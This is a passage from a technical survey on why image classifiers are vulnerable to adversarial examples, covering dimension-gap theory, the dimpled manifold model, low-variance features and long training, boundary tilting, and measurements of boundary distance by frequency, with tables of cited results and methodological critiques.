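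The theorem requires $D\tau^2$ to be at most of order $d$, which limits the length of the offsets. At that limit, the Euclidean bound off the manifold is proportional to $\sqrt{1 + d/g}$. With $d = 100$, raising the gap $g$ from 100 to 1,000 lowers this bound by 26%, and raising it further can lower the bound by at most another 5%. The sup-norm bound keeps falling towards zero as the gap grows, and is about eight times smaller at a gap of 100,000 than at 1,000. In the Euclidean norm, the bounds off and along the manifold are of the same order at the limit, so only the sup-norm result distinguishes off-manifold attacks from attacks along the manifold.

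The other assumptions are:

- Each cluster mean has length $\sqrt d$, and the means are nearly perpendicular.
- Inputs deviate from their cluster mean by at most $\sqrt2\ln d$, and the noise has length at most 1.
- The offsets are large compared with the noise.
- Training has reached its limit.

With the published constants, these conditions exclude realistic images. The condition on the cluster means includes an error term of $2(1+\sqrt2)\sqrt d\,\ln d$, and $k$ times this term must stay below $d/10$. Even for two clusters, $d$ must be at least about two million.

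### How many dimensions images have

Haldar and colleagues estimated $d$ for real images in three ways. Local principal component analysis counts the directions in which small neighbourhoods of the data vary. The other two methods, a maximum-likelihood estimate and the two-nearest-neighbour estimate, use the distances between an input and its closest neighbours. These distances are more alike when the data has more dimensions. For example, the second-nearest neighbour is typically about 7% farther away than the nearest in 15 dimensions and about 3% farther in 30.

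| Dataset | Input dimensions | Local PCA | Maximum likelihood | Two nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 38 | 13.4 | 14.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 9 | 27.7 | 31.7 |
| ImageNet dogs and churches | 307,200 | 12 | 22.8 | 31.3 |

Even which dataset has more dimensions depends on the method. Local PCA gives MNIST four times as many dimensions as CIFAR-10, while the neighbour-based methods give it about half as many as CIFAR-10. For single digits, local PCA estimates range from 8 for the 1s to 32 for the 8s, while two-nearest-neighbour estimates range only from 13 to 17. Salvatore and colleagues add that the two-nearest-neighbour method underestimates the dimension unless the number of samples grows exponentially with the dimension.

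The disagreement hardly affects the dimension gap, which is at least 95% of the input dimensions for all three datasets. It affects the perturbation size more. If the offsets have a fixed length, the theorem's off-manifold bounds are proportional to $d$, so the choice of method changes them by a factor of 3.5 for CIFAR-10.

### Tests of the dimension gap

In simulations with $d = 100$, Haldar and colleagues trained networks of 2,000 hidden neurons on 1,000 points and measured how strong an attack had to be to reduce accuracy to 10%. As $D$ grew, the Euclidean thresholds followed the trends in the theorem, and the unrestricted attacks lay less and less along the manifold. With $D$ fixed at 2,000, increasing $d$ made the networks more robust.

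In the sup norm, the thresholds fell both along the manifold and off it. The simulation spread the signal over all $D$ coordinates, so an attack on the signal could also change many coordinates slightly. Multiplying the sup-norm thresholds by $\sqrt D$ gave curves similar to the Euclidean ones. Much of the sup-norm decline therefore comes from the number of coordinates the attacker can change.

Adding a grey frame to MNIST images does not test the effect of cluster offsets, because the frame is identical in every image. A frame three pixels wide raises $D$ from 784 to 1,156 but adds no difference between clusters. The growing vulnerability supports a general link with input dimension, but it may be caused by something other than cluster offsets, such as random starting weights that ten passes of training did not remove.

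Haldar and colleagues also trained ResNet-18 convolutional networks to tell dogs from churches in photographs 64, 128 or 320 pixels wide. The estimated intrinsic dimension barely changed with resolution, and accuracy was about 99% throughout. Networks trained on larger images were more vulnerable to sup-norm attacks of up to 16/255. But the same limit per pixel makes attacks stronger at high resolution, because it allows a perturbation with five times the Euclidean length at 320 pixels as at 64. Euclidean attacks with a limit scaled to image size would separate this effect from that of the dimension gap.

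### The dimpled manifold model

The cluster model is still made of flat pieces. In *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021) proposed a model for images that lie on a curved, low-dimensional surface, the image manifold. In this model, the decision boundary first moves close to the manifold, then bends around the training images.

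Suppose the manifold is a horizontal sheet in three-dimensional space, with red and blue training points scattered over it. Where the boundary starts far above the sheet, the network puts every point in the same class, say blue. Training then pulls the boundary down at the red points, which are misclassified, and exerts little force at the blue ones. Where the boundary starts below the sheet, training pulls it up at the blue points. Shamir and colleagues call this first phase, in which the boundary moves closer to the sheet, clinging. In the second phase, dimpling, the boundary forms shallow bumps that pass below the red points and above the blue ones.

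The dimples can stay shallow if the network's output changes steeply in the direction perpendicular to the sheet. That steepness also lets an attacker cross the boundary with a small move in that direction, even if the nearest training point of the other class is far away along the sheet. The perturbation looks like noise because it is perpendicular to the differences between real images.

Shamir and colleagues plotted both phases for two-layer networks with 4,000 hidden neurons, trained on a line of points in the plane and on a sheet of points in three dimensions. The sheet was at height 0.5, so the weights on the vertical coordinate received a gradient and worked as extra biases. The clinging therefore need not come from untrained weights alone. Melamed and colleagues later proved that small off-manifold perturbations exist in the special case of flat subspaces, but their theorems do not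 describe the two phases.

Shamir and colleagues measured the average distance from test images to the decision boundary while a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10. This distance fell quickly in the first few passes through the data and then fluctuated without falling further. This fits the model, but the boundary could also have approached the images along the manifold.

To separate the two cases, they approximated the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and reconstructs it. Small changes to the code give the manifold's directions near an image. They then restricted attacks either to those directions or to the perpendicular ones. If the shortest perturbation had a random direction, restricting it to $k$ of $n$ dimensions would lengthen it by a factor of about $\sqrt{n/k}$, which is listed in the last column of the table.

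| Dataset | Manifold dimensions | Attack off the manifold, relative to unrestricted | Attack along the manifold, relative to unrestricted | Expected along the manifold by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 16 of 784 | 1.03 | 3.6 | 7.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 128 of 3,072 | 1.01 | 6.2 | 4.9 |
| ImageNet | 3,584 of 150,528 | 1.02 | 5.7 | 6.5 |

Attacks off the manifold were almost as short as unrestricted ones, while attacks along it were several times longer, roughly as expected by chance. CIFAR-10 was the only dataset on which the networks were more sensitive to off-manifold directions than expected by chance. On MNIST, attacks along the manifold were about half as long as expected by chance. Shamir and colleagues suggest this may be because a linear classifier can do well on that dataset.

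The results therefore show that these networks had not become invariant to off-manifold directions, but not that training favors those directions. If the networks had become invariant, attacks restricted to those directions would have been much longer than unrestricted ones.

The autoencoders also located the manifold only roughly. On CIFAR-10, the average distance between an image and its reconstruction was 7.9, while an unrestricted attack needed a perturbation of about 0.3. The directions counted as on-manifold were therefore those at the reconstruction, which was about 26 times farther from the image than the decision boundary was.

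### Criticism and rival accounts

Kilcher (2021) disagreed with the dimpled manifold model in a video review, *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning (Research Paper Explained)*, and published replication code. The survey *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020) found too little evidence that adversarial examples lie off the data manifold.

A network can be vulnerable even when the data has almost as many dimensions as the input space. In *Adversarial Spheres*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues studied classifiers that distinguish two concentric spheres in a high-dimensional space. A sphere has only one dimension fewer than the space around it, but almost all of its points lie close to any region that covers a small, fixed share of it. For example, suppose a classifier errs on 1% of a sphere of radius 1 in 500 dimensions. Even if the errors form a single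 cap, the shape that keeps them farthest from other points, a typical point is only about 0.1 from it, and an attacker can reach the cap by moving along the sphere.

Shamir and colleagues describe their model as compatible with Ilyas and colleagues' view that networks rely on predictive features that people do not notice. Ilyas and colleagues trained a network only on adversarial images, labelled with the wrong classes the attacks targeted, and found that it classified ordinary images well. In Shamir and colleagues' model, the attacks push images of the two classes to opposite sides of the manifold. A new network that fits the shifted images with their wrong labels therefore learns nearly the same boundary as the original network.

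But the model does not explain why the same perturbation often fools networks with different designs and training data. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, propose that the main cause of adversarial examples may instead be superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. They note that researchers have not agreed on a mechanism.

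### Gradients that resemble images

When plotted as an image, the input gradient of a network trained on clean data usually looks like noise, while that of an adversarially trained network often shows recognizable shapes. Shamir and colleagues attribute this difference to the depth of the dimples. They argue that adversarial training pushes the boundary away from the manifold but hardly changes the distance to it along the manifold, so the gradient tilts towards the directions in which real images differ.

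The boundary distances give a rough estimate of this tilt. If the boundary is $a$ away along the manifold and $b$ away perpendicular to it, then under a linear approximation, the fraction of the squared gradient length that lies along the manifold is $b^2/(a^2+b^2)$. On CIFAR-10, $a$ was 1.87 and $b$ was about 0.30, so the fraction is about 3%. If adversarial training raised $b$ to 1.87 and left $a$ unchanged, the fraction would be 50%.

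Perturbations along the manifold look meaningful. The on-manifold part of one attack darkened strokes to open the two loops of an MNIST 8 and turn it into a 2. An attack restricted to the manifold recoloured a CIFAR-10 plane and shortened its wings to turn it into a bird.

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models Have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, proved that if a model is much more robust off the manifold than along it, its input gradients lie approximately on the manifold. They also showed that the most accurate possible classifier has this property. Among networks trained for robustness by several methods, those that were more robust off the manifold tended to have gradients closer to those of a generative model of images. But too much robustness reduces accuracy, because a classifier has to respond to some changes along the manifold to tell the classes apart.

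This suggests that robust training should concentrate on off-manifold directions. Altinisik, Messaoud and colleagues, in *Explaining the role of Intrinsic Dimensionality in Adversarial Training*, similarly argue that training on off-manifold adversarial examples improves robustness, while using on-manifold ones improves accuracy on new data.

### The open problem for curved data

Melamed and colleagues pose the general case as an open problem. For a network trained on labelled points from a manifold, they ask under what conditions on the manifold, the data distribution and the network a point has a small adversarial perturbation perpendicular to the manifold at that point. Their theorems cover the case of a flat subspace, where the perpendicular directions are the same at every point. These directions are also the same for every cluster in Haldar and colleagues' model, because its flat pieces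 are parallel.

This simplification does not hold for curved data. On a circle in the plane, the direction perpendicular to the curve at the top is tangent to it at the side. Training points at the side therefore train the weights that an attack on a point at the top would use. Training changes every weight component, so a proof has to account for how all of them change.

Two earlier papers address parts of the problem. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, model each class as a separate low-dimensional manifold. He, Tsai and Ward (2022), in *Side Effects of Learning from Low-Dimensional Data Embedded in a Euclidean Space*, instead use flat subspaces with noise added perpendicular to them. They study how this noise and the network's depth affect the learned function off the subspace.

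Salvatore and colleagues measure the dimension of the region that a network confidently assigns to a class, which does not require finding the perpendicular directions. For CLIP, a model that matches images with text, these regions have about 135,000 of 150,528 possible dimensions, while natural images of one kind have about 20. A nonsense caption gave a region just as large. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional regions were more robust, and images lay farther from their regions.

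To explain the link, Salvatore and colleagues calculated the distance from a random point to a randomly placed ellipsoid in the space of CIFAR-10 images. As the ellipsoid's dimension rose from very low to full, the squared distance fell from about 500 to about 50, which means the distance fell from about 22 to about 7. Even the smaller distance is more than 20 times the length of the CIFAR-10 attacks that Shamir and colleagues measured, so dimension alone does not explain why the boundary is so close to real images.

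## Low-variance features that carry the label

A classifier can separate some classes only if it uses a low-variance direction. Two accounts of how such directions lead to adversarial examples disagree about the effect of longer training. In one, the network has not yet learned to use the low-variance features, so more training makes it more robust. In the other, a fully trained classifier already relies on them too much.

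### Birds and insects

In *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability*, Haldar and colleagues illustrate the first account with birds and insects. Wing length varies widely and separates most birds from most insects, but some insects have longer wings than a hummingbird. Where wing lengths overlap, the classifier needs a second feature, the beak.

In the mathematical version, each input has $d$ high-variance coordinates, like wing length, and $g$ low-variance coordinates, like the beak. Along each high-variance coordinate, one class is spread evenly from $-k$ to $l-k$ and the other from $-(l-k)$ to $k$, so the two overlap between $-k$ and $k$. The share of each class that lies in the overlap is $\nu = (2k/l)^d$. (The paper's formula omits the 2.) The classes do not overlap along the low-variance coordinates. Within each class, the standard deviation is $\sigma_\parallel$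 along the high-variance coordinates and a smaller $\sigma_\perp$ along the low-variance ones.

The first of two main theorems covers logistic regression and a two-layer network without nonlinearities. Up to constants, the number of gradient steps that brings the weights within $\delta$ of their best values is

$$T_\parallel \sim \log\frac{1}{\delta}, \qquad T_\perp \sim \left(\frac{\sigma_\parallel}{\sigma_\perp}\right)^2 \log\frac{1}{\delta}$$

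As in linear regression, all directions share one step size, and the direction with the highest variance limits it. If the standard deviations of two directions differ by a factor of 10, the weights along the low-variance direction take 100 times as many steps to converge.

The second theorem shows that the loss falls quickly to about $\nu \log 2$, then continues to fall at the slow rate. A classifier that ignores the beak can only guess in the overlap, and each guess has a loss of $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. With a 1% overlap, the loss is about 0.007 when the slow phase begins. Training seems to have finished, although the classifier has barely begun to use the beak. Haldar and colleagues call this an illusion of convergence. If the classes do not overlap, there is no slow phase.

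The proofs give only an upper bound on the number of steps needed. They also count only the variance within each class, which is zero for a yes-or-no feature such as a beak, so the paper concludes that learning it would take infinitely long. But the difference between the classes also produces a gradient. If the beak coordinate is $+m$ for every bird and $-m$ for every insect, and the classes are equally common, its total variance is $m^2$, which determines how fast learning starts. Learning is therefore slow only if the gap between the classes is small too.

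### How much robustness a small gap can give

A small gap limits how much robustness the feature can provide. Suppose birds have wing coordinates spread evenly from −0.5 to 9.5 and insects from −9.5 to 0.5, and the beak coordinate is 0.1 for birds and −0.1 for insects. A linear classifier adds the wing coordinate to a multiple of the beak coordinate and answers "bird" if the total is positive. Its accuracy under attacks of different Euclidean lengths is:

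| Weight on the beak, relative to the wing | No attack | Attack of length 0.05 | Attack of length 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 94.5% | 93% |
| 5 | 100% | 97% | 90% |
| 50 | 100% | 100% | 45% |
| Beak only | 100% | 100% | 0% |

Logistic regression trained for long enough approaches the last row, because using only the beak gives the largest minimum distance to the boundary. Longer training helps against attacks shorter than 0.1, half the gap between the classes, but makes the classifier much more vulnerable to longer ones. As training continues, the distance from a bird with average wings to the boundary falls from 4.5 units to 0.1.

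A nonlinear network can avoid most of this damage by using the beak only where wing lengths overlap. In Haldar and colleagues' plots of a small network, the boundary slowly becomes more robust when the classes overlap and settles early when they do not. But no classifier can protect both classes where wing lengths overlap. A bird and an insect with the same wing length are 0.2 apart, so at least one is within 0.1 of the boundary or already misclassified.

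The same limit applies to the average difference between classes along any direction. For two equally common classes, the total variance along a direction is the variance within the classes plus the square of half the gap between their means, so half the gap cannot exceed the standard deviation. On CIFAR-10, pixel values have a standard deviation of about 0.25, so the 2,856 components that share the last 5% of the variance have an average standard deviation of roughly 0.06. The usual sup-norm limit of 8/255 lets an attacker move an image about ten times that far along a typical wave-like component. The average class difference along a single low-variance component therefore cannot protect against such attacks, although a network might find more robust features in nonlinear combinations of many components.

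### Long training and second-order methods

Second-order methods such as Newton's method address the slow convergence by multiplying the gradient by the inverse of the matrix of second derivatives, which gives larger steps in directions where the loss curves little. Computing this matrix for a network takes too much computation, so Haldar and colleagues used KFAC, which approximates it one layer at a time. *On The Concurrence of Layer-wise Preconditioning Methods and Provable Feature Learning* (2025) supports this choice by proving that SGD can fail to learn useful features when the input variances are unequal, and that a variant of KFAC corrects the failure. Adam-style rescaling did not correct it.

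Haldar and colleagues trained small convolutional networks on unaltered images from MNIST and FashionMNIST, a similar collection of clothing pictures. They trained for 1,000 epochs (passes through the data), using either Adam alone or Adam with KFAC. The training loss was close to zero after about 10 epochs, and test accuracy hardly changed after that. But accuracy under attack kept rising, much faster with KFAC. On CIFAR-10 they trained for 4,000 epochs with Adam alone, because they had only one graphics processor.

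| Dataset | Training | Sup-norm attack limit | Accuracy under attack | Results they cite for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Adam and KFAC | 0.3 | about 80% | 3.5% after clean training |
| FashionMNIST | Adam and KFAC | 0.3 | about 40% | none given |
| CIFAR-10 | Adam | 8/255 | about 60% | 0% after clean training, 47.04% after adversarial training |

The CIFAR-10 result would mean that clean training, if continued for long enough, beats a well-known form of adversarial training by 13 percentage points.

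The gains disappeared when the networks included batch normalization, a common component that rescales activations to a standard mean and variance within each batch. Haldar and colleagues attribute this to training converging to a different solution. Ordinary ReLU networks tend towards the largest possible minimum margin, while earlier theory on simpler models found that batch normalization favours equal margins for all training points. If this is right, many modern networks would gain nothing from longer training.

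### Was the attack strong enough?

All these accuracies come from one attack, projected gradient descent (PGD). At each step, PGD computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, changes every pixel by a fixed amount in the direction that raises the loss, and clips each pixel's total change to the allowed limit. Haldar and colleagues ran PGD once per image, using steps of 2/255 and just enough of them to reach the limit (4 for CIFAR-10 and 38 for the other datasets). An attack starting from the original image therefore had no steps left to correct a poor start. *Make Some Noise* (2022) follows earlier work in using 50 steps and 10 restarts.

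More seriously, long training can leave PGD without a usable gradient. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss shrinks exponentially as the correct class's lead in score over the other classes increases. This is harmless at first because PGD uses only the sign of each entry. But in single precision, which computers usually use for these numbers, the probability of the correct class rounds to exactly 1 once the lead exceeds about 17, and part of the gradient is lost. Beyond roughly 100, the rest rounds to zero and the attack stops moving. The network then appears robust even if the decision boundary is very close.

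Haldar and colleagues do not report how large the scores became, so it is unclear whether this happened. If it did, it would explain why measured robustness kept rising after the loss had reached zero. It might also explain the failure with batch normalization. In an ordinary network, every layer can grow and enlarge the scores. In the batch-normalized MNIST network, the last normalization cancels any growth in the layers before it, so only that normalization's scale factors and the final layer can enlarge the scores. The scores might then have stayed small enough for PGD to work.

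Dividing all the scores by a large constant before computing the loss would be a simple test, because it restores the gradient without changing any prediction. The standard check is AutoAttack, a set of four attacks. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) points out that one of them, Square Attack, needs no gradients, so small gradients are unlikely to make AutoAttack overestimate robustness. According to *ZeroGrad* (2021), many earlier defences had much lower accuracy under AutoAttack than under other common attacks. But some methods pass, including one that trains the network to have small loss gradients, which raises the same suspicion. When *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) extended AutoAttack with further attacks, including one based on a different loss, the success rate against this network increased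 by only 0.08%.

*Adversarial Vulnerability from On-Manifold Inseparability and Poor Off-Manifold Convergence* (Haldar, Xing and colleagues, 2026), the journal version, repeats in its abstract that robustness improves significantly with longer training or second-order methods. No one appears to have published an independent test of the long-trained networks with AutoAttack. Until someone does, the figures of 80%, 40% and 60% are best read as upper limits on the networks' true robustness.

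Theory also gives reason to doubt that longer training helps in general. *Feature Purification* (2020) proves that, in a different model of the data, clean training leaves a network vulnerable even after a number of steps proportional to $d^{\log d}$, where $d$ is the input dimension. This grows faster than any power of $d$, and for an image the size of an MNIST digit, $d^{\log d}$ is about $10^{19}$. Moving every input along one fixed direction, with the sign chosen by its label, makes the network misclassify almost all of them.

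### Boundary tilting

Tanay and Griffin (2016) had earlier given the opposite account in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*. They argued that adversarial examples arise when the decision boundary tilts so that it lies close to the data. Tilting along a low-variance direction has little effect on accuracy. For example, they considered normally distributed data with variance 1 along one direction and 0.000001 along another. They calculated that turning a linear classifier's weight vector from 9 to 81 degrees away from the first direction, towards the second, changes the predicted class of only 0.2% of inputs but brings the boundary about six times closer to a typical input.

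Tanay and Griffin measure tilt as an angle from the nearest-centroid classifier, which assigns an input to the class with the closer mean. They trained support vector machines (SVMs), linear classifiers that maximize the distance between the boundary and the nearest training points. A regularized SVM can misclassify some training points to get a larger distance to the rest, while an unregularized one has to fit every point.

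Their first problem used images whose left half was random noise and whose right half was black for one class and white for the other. They then replaced 5% of the images with pure noise but kept the labels. The regularized SVM misclassified 2.2% of the training images and still relied on the right half. The unregularized SVM classified every training image correctly by using small accidental differences between the noise images. Its adversarial perturbations were barely visible and looked like noise, as those of deep networks often do.

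They also trained SVMs to tell 3s from 7s in MNIST. The last column of the table gives the distance from a class mean to the boundary, as a fraction of the same distance for the nearest-centroid classifier. If the boundary passes midway between the class means, this fraction can be calculated from the angle.

| Data | Training | Tilt | Relative distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black or white half, 5% noise images | Regularized | 3° | 1.00 |
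| Black or white half, 5% noise images | Unregularized | 87° | 0.05 |
| MNIST 3s and 7s | Strongest regularization | 4° | 1.00 |
| MNIST 3s and 7s | Weakest regularization | 83° | 0.13 |
| MNIST 3s and 7s, each pixel rescaled | Regularization chosen for accuracy | 86° | 0.08 |
| MNIST 3s and 7s, whitened | Regularization chosen for accuracy | 90° | almost 0 |

As Tanay and Griffin weakened the regularization on the original MNIST images, the SVM first put more weight on high-variance directions, and test error fell. Below a certain regularization strength, weight moved to low-variance directions and test error rose, while training error approached zero. The SVM never put weight on directions with no variance, because doing so cannot improve its fit to the training data.

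The last two rows show that regularization may fail if the inputs have been rescaled. Whitening divides each principal component by its standard deviation, so directions in which the data hardly vary end up with the same variance as the others, and the penalty no longer discourages large weights on the original pixels. Rounding errors had left a tiny variance in some components that should have had none, and whitening magnified it. The resulting classifier had a test error of 1.5%, but a perturbation of length around $10^{-18}$ could change its output. Tanay and Griffin note that setting a minimum variance for rescaling would prevent this extreme case.

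This result is a reason for caution with second-order methods, since Newton's method speeds up a linear predictor's learning in the same way as whitening its inputs. The two are not equivalent here, however, because whitening changed which weights incurred a large penalty, while a second-order method mainly changes how fast each weight is learned.

### When each prediction holds

The two accounts assume different reasons for the overlap between classes. Haldar and colleagues' model has a real low-variance feature that separates the overlapping classes, even on new inputs. Tanay and Griffin's noise images have no such feature, so the classifier can fit the labels only by using accidental differences. In *How Benign is Benign Overfitting?*, Sanyal, Kanade and colleagues (2021) also investigated bad data and poorly trained models as causes of adversarial vulnerability.

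Longer training should therefore improve robustness if the labels are clean, the low-variance feature is real, the gap along it is more than twice the size of the attack, and the network can use the feature only in the overlap. It should reduce robustness if the remaining training errors come from noise or the gap is too narrow. In the table above, a narrow gap reduces robustness for the birds and insects even without noise.

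Learning a real feature should raise test accuracy, while fitting noise should lower it. In Haldar and colleagues' experiments, test accuracy stayed flat as measured robustness rose, so it does not indicate whether the features were real or accidental. On MNIST, accuracy was already near 100% and had little room to rise.

Tanay and Griffin suggested that deep networks also suffer from tilting caused by overfitting, because their perturbations look similar to those of linear classifiers. This was a hypothesis, as all their experiments used linear classifiers. They did not know how to regularize deep networks effectively, or whether it was possible.

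### Irrelevant frequencies

Ma and colleagues examined how much image classifiers need low-variance directions by training networks on images with some wave patterns removed, then testing them on complete images. In one version they removed the patterns with the smallest amplitudes, and in the other those with the highest frequencies. They call the removed patterns irrelevant frequencies. Test accuracy stayed high even when more than half of the patterns were removed.

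"Irrelevant" features here are ones a classifier can do without, though they may still carry information about the label. For example, a fine texture might identify an animal that is already recognizable from its outline. Ma and colleagues argue that training teaches a network to use the relevant information correctly but leaves its use of the rest underconstrained. This fits their finding that networks trained with Adam and RMSProp were more sensitive to high-frequency noise than SGD-trained networks of similar accuracy.

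The result limits how much the classes can overlap along the high-variance directions, but it does not rule out Haldar and colleagues' account, which needs only a small overlap. If removing the low-variance half of an image lowered accuracy by one percentage point, the overlap would be about 2%, because guessing is right half the time. For two classes, the slow phase of training would then begin at a loss of about 0.014. The low-variance features would matter little for accuracy, but they could still affect the decision boundary near the most ambiguous images.

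### Adversarial training as added variance

Haldar and colleagues also use their theory to explain why adversarial training produces robust networks. Clean inputs hardly vary along some directions, but adversarial training uses perturbed copies of each input, which vary along every direction. The perturbations increase the smallest variances by the largest proportion, so the network learns faster along those directions.

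For example, if two directions have standard deviations of 1 and 0.01, learning along the second takes about 10,000 times as many steps as learning along the first. Adding independent variation with a standard deviation of 0.1 to both changes their standard deviations to about 1.005 and 0.1005, and the ratio of steps falls to 100.

But adversarial perturbations depend on the label, because they push each input towards the other class. If they are longer than half the gap along a low-variance feature, the perturbed birds and insects swap sides, and the feature becomes misleading. Haldar and colleagues therefore assume that the attack is smaller than the margin between the classes. When it is larger, adversarial training should teach the network to ignore the feature rather than learn it faster.

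*Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures, based on boundary tilting, that adversarial training removes the boundary's tilt along low-variance directions. This could be true even if adversarial training helps a network learn low-variance features, because greater variance can both speed up learning and reduce the final weight. In Ilyas and colleagues' model of two normally distributed classes, adversarial training acts as if every variance were larger, and the weights along the smallest-variance directions shrink most. A network could therefore learn its low-variance weights sooner and still end up with a boundary that tilts less.

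## Distance to the boundary, measured direction by direction

The theories discussed so far predict the directions in which a network's decision boundary should be close to the data or far from it. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues measured these distances, then altered the training data to see how the boundary moved. They concluded that networks create boundaries only along discriminative directions and are nearly invariant to all others. Their data support the narrower claim that the networks were nearly invariant to directions they did not use, some of which were highly informative about the label.

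### Searching one subspace at a time

The method takes a network that works correctly and a set of images, usually 1,000. For each image, the DeepFool algorithm estimates the distance to the boundary within a series of subspaces, which gives a profile of the boundary around the images. Projected gradient descent is unsuitable because it fixes the length of the perturbation in advance and looks for the most damaging one of that length.

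For photographs and digits, each subspace consists of a square block of wave patterns from the discrete cosine transform, and the blocks run from the lowest frequencies to the highest. A block contains 8 by 8 neighbouring frequencies on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 16 by 16 on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. With three colour channels, a CIFAR-10 block spans 192 input directions and an ImageNet block spans 768, so distances on different datasets are not directly comparable.

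The measured distance to the boundary depends on the choice of basis. When Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues used random directions instead of wave patterns, the distance was about the same in every subspace, because each subspace contained a small share of the directions to which the network was sensitive.

A reviewer of the paper by Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues asked whether DeepFool's error might depend on how discriminative a direction is. The concern is reasonable for large measured distances, which are less certain than small ones. Where the gradient within a subspace is nearly zero, DeepFool's first step is very long and can jump over a nearer part of the boundary.

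### One informative direction among 100

The first test used artificial data with 100 input dimensions, in which a single direction carried the label. The other 99 directions contained random noise with standard deviation 1. A random rotation mixed all the coordinates, so no single input entry corresponded to the informative direction. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues trained a network with 10 hidden layers of 500 neurons on 10,000 such points, and it classified every test point correctly. They then repeated the measurement with logistic regression, a linear classifier.

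| Directions searched | Deep network, median | Deep network, middle 90% | Logistic regression, median |
|---|---|---|---|
| The informative direction | 2.50 | 1.74 to 3.22 | 2.49 |
| All 99 noise directions | 12.36 | 4.85 to 31.60 | 38.3 |
| A random 3-dimensional part of the noise directions | 102 | 30.68 to 229.5 | 193 |
| A random 3-dimensional subspace of the whole space | 27.90 | 17.21 to 80.61 | 12.08 |

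The boundary was about five times farther away in the noise directions than along the informative one. Most of the difference between the distances of 102 and 12.36 comes from the number of directions searched, not from greater invariance in the network. For a linear classifier equally sensitive to all 99 noise directions, a distance of 12.36 when searching all of them together would become about 71 when searching only three.

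The deep network was about three times as sensitive to the noise as logistic regression. For one point in twenty, a move of 4.85 or less in the noise directions changed the network's answer. The noise part of a typical point has a length of about 10, so the paper's description, "approximately invariant", is somewhat too strong.

According to the paper, the classes lie at +5 and −5 along the informative direction, which puts the midline at a distance of 5, but both classifiers have a median distance of about 2.5 in that direction. Given the logistic regression distances of 2.49 and 38.3, noise of standard deviation 1 should spread the distances along the informative direction by $2.49/38.3 = 0.065$. The middle 90% should then run from 2.38 to 2.60, and the reported range is 2.39 to 2.60. The noise therefore had its stated size, and the classes most likely lay at +2.5 and −2.5, with 5 as the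 gap between them. *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (Modas, 2022), a doctoral thesis by one of the authors, repeats the same description and distances.

### Why no distance is infinite

Even a linear classifier puts some weight on pure noise when the training set is finite. The paper's appendix derives how much for one step of gradient descent from zero weights. Let the classes lie at $+a$ and $-a$ along the informative direction, and let the noise have standard deviation $\sigma$. With $N$ training points and a step size of 1, the weights after the step are

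$$w = \sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i x_i$$

Along the informative direction, every term equals $a$, so the weight is $Na$. Along a noise direction, the terms have random signs, and their sum has a standard deviation of only $\sqrt N \sigma$. Since boundary distance is inversely proportional to weight, the distance $d_1$ along the informative direction and the distance $d_S$ in a part of the noise with $S$ dimensions satisfy

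$$\frac{d_1^2}{d_S^2} = \frac{\sigma^2}{N a^2}\,\chi^2_S$$

where $\chi^2_S$ is the sum of the squares of $S$ independent standard normal numbers, which averages $S$. (The proposition as printed has a factor of $N\sigma^2$ instead, which its proof contradicts.) The noise directions are thus farther away by a factor of about $(a/\sigma)\sqrt{N/S}$. Doubling that factor takes four times as much data, and no finite amount makes it infinite.

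With $a = 2.5$ and 10,000 points, the formula gives a distance to the boundary of about 63 when moving in all 99 noise directions together and about 360 when moving in only three of them. Logistic regression's distances were a little over half as large. The deep network's distance of 12.36 is well below all of these, so finite data alone does not explain its sensitivity to the noise.

The result also depends on how strongly the noise varies. He, Tsai and Ward (2022), in *Side Effects of Learning from Low-dimensional Data Embedded in a Euclidean Space*, found that linear regression puts weights of order $1/(\sigma\sqrt N)$ on directions with only a little noise, consistent with the least-squares formula for weight error. A model that is nearly invariant to strong noise may therefore not be nearly invariant to weak noise.

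### Distances by frequency

On MNIST and ImageNet, the boundary was close at low frequencies and far away at high ones. Judging by the scales of the published plots, the largest median distances were around 50 for a LeNet (a small convolutional network) on MNIST and around 15 for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, no two MNIST images can be more than 28 apart, so a perturbation of length 50 cannot turn one valid image into another. On CIFAR-10, the distances for a DenseNet-121 were much more even, with medians up to about 5. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues concluded that this network used features at all frequencies.

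To check that the pattern came from the data and not just from the networks, they swapped low and high frequencies in every image and trained new networks. The swap only reorders the wave coefficients, so it doesn't change the distances between images. The LeNet remained accurate on the swapped digits, at 99.34%. The ResNet-50 reached 68.12% on swapped ImageNet after a shortened training run, compared with 76.15% on the original. On both datasets, the small distances to the boundary moved to the high frequencies and the large ones to the low frequencies. On CIFAR-10, there was little pattern to reverse.

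The reversal was incomplete. On MNIST, the largest median distances for LeNet fell from around 50 to around 30. Modas writes that this observation prompted later research, which found that the architecture itself favours certain directions.

The swap shows that the boundary follows the data, but not which property of the data. In natural images, low frequencies have most of the variance and much of the information about the label, and the swap moves both. The artificial data has the same weakness, since its informative direction also has the largest variance.

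### Removing frequencies

A more direct test removes information from chosen directions. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues made a low-pass version of CIFAR-10 by keeping only the lowest 16 by 16 of the 32 by 32 frequencies in each colour channel. This sets the variance to zero along 2,304 of the 3,072 input directions, while the images look almost the same to a person. The accuracies were:

| Training images | Network | Tested on original images | Tested on low-pass images |
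|---|---|---|---|
| Original | VGG-19 | 89.39% | 61.4% |
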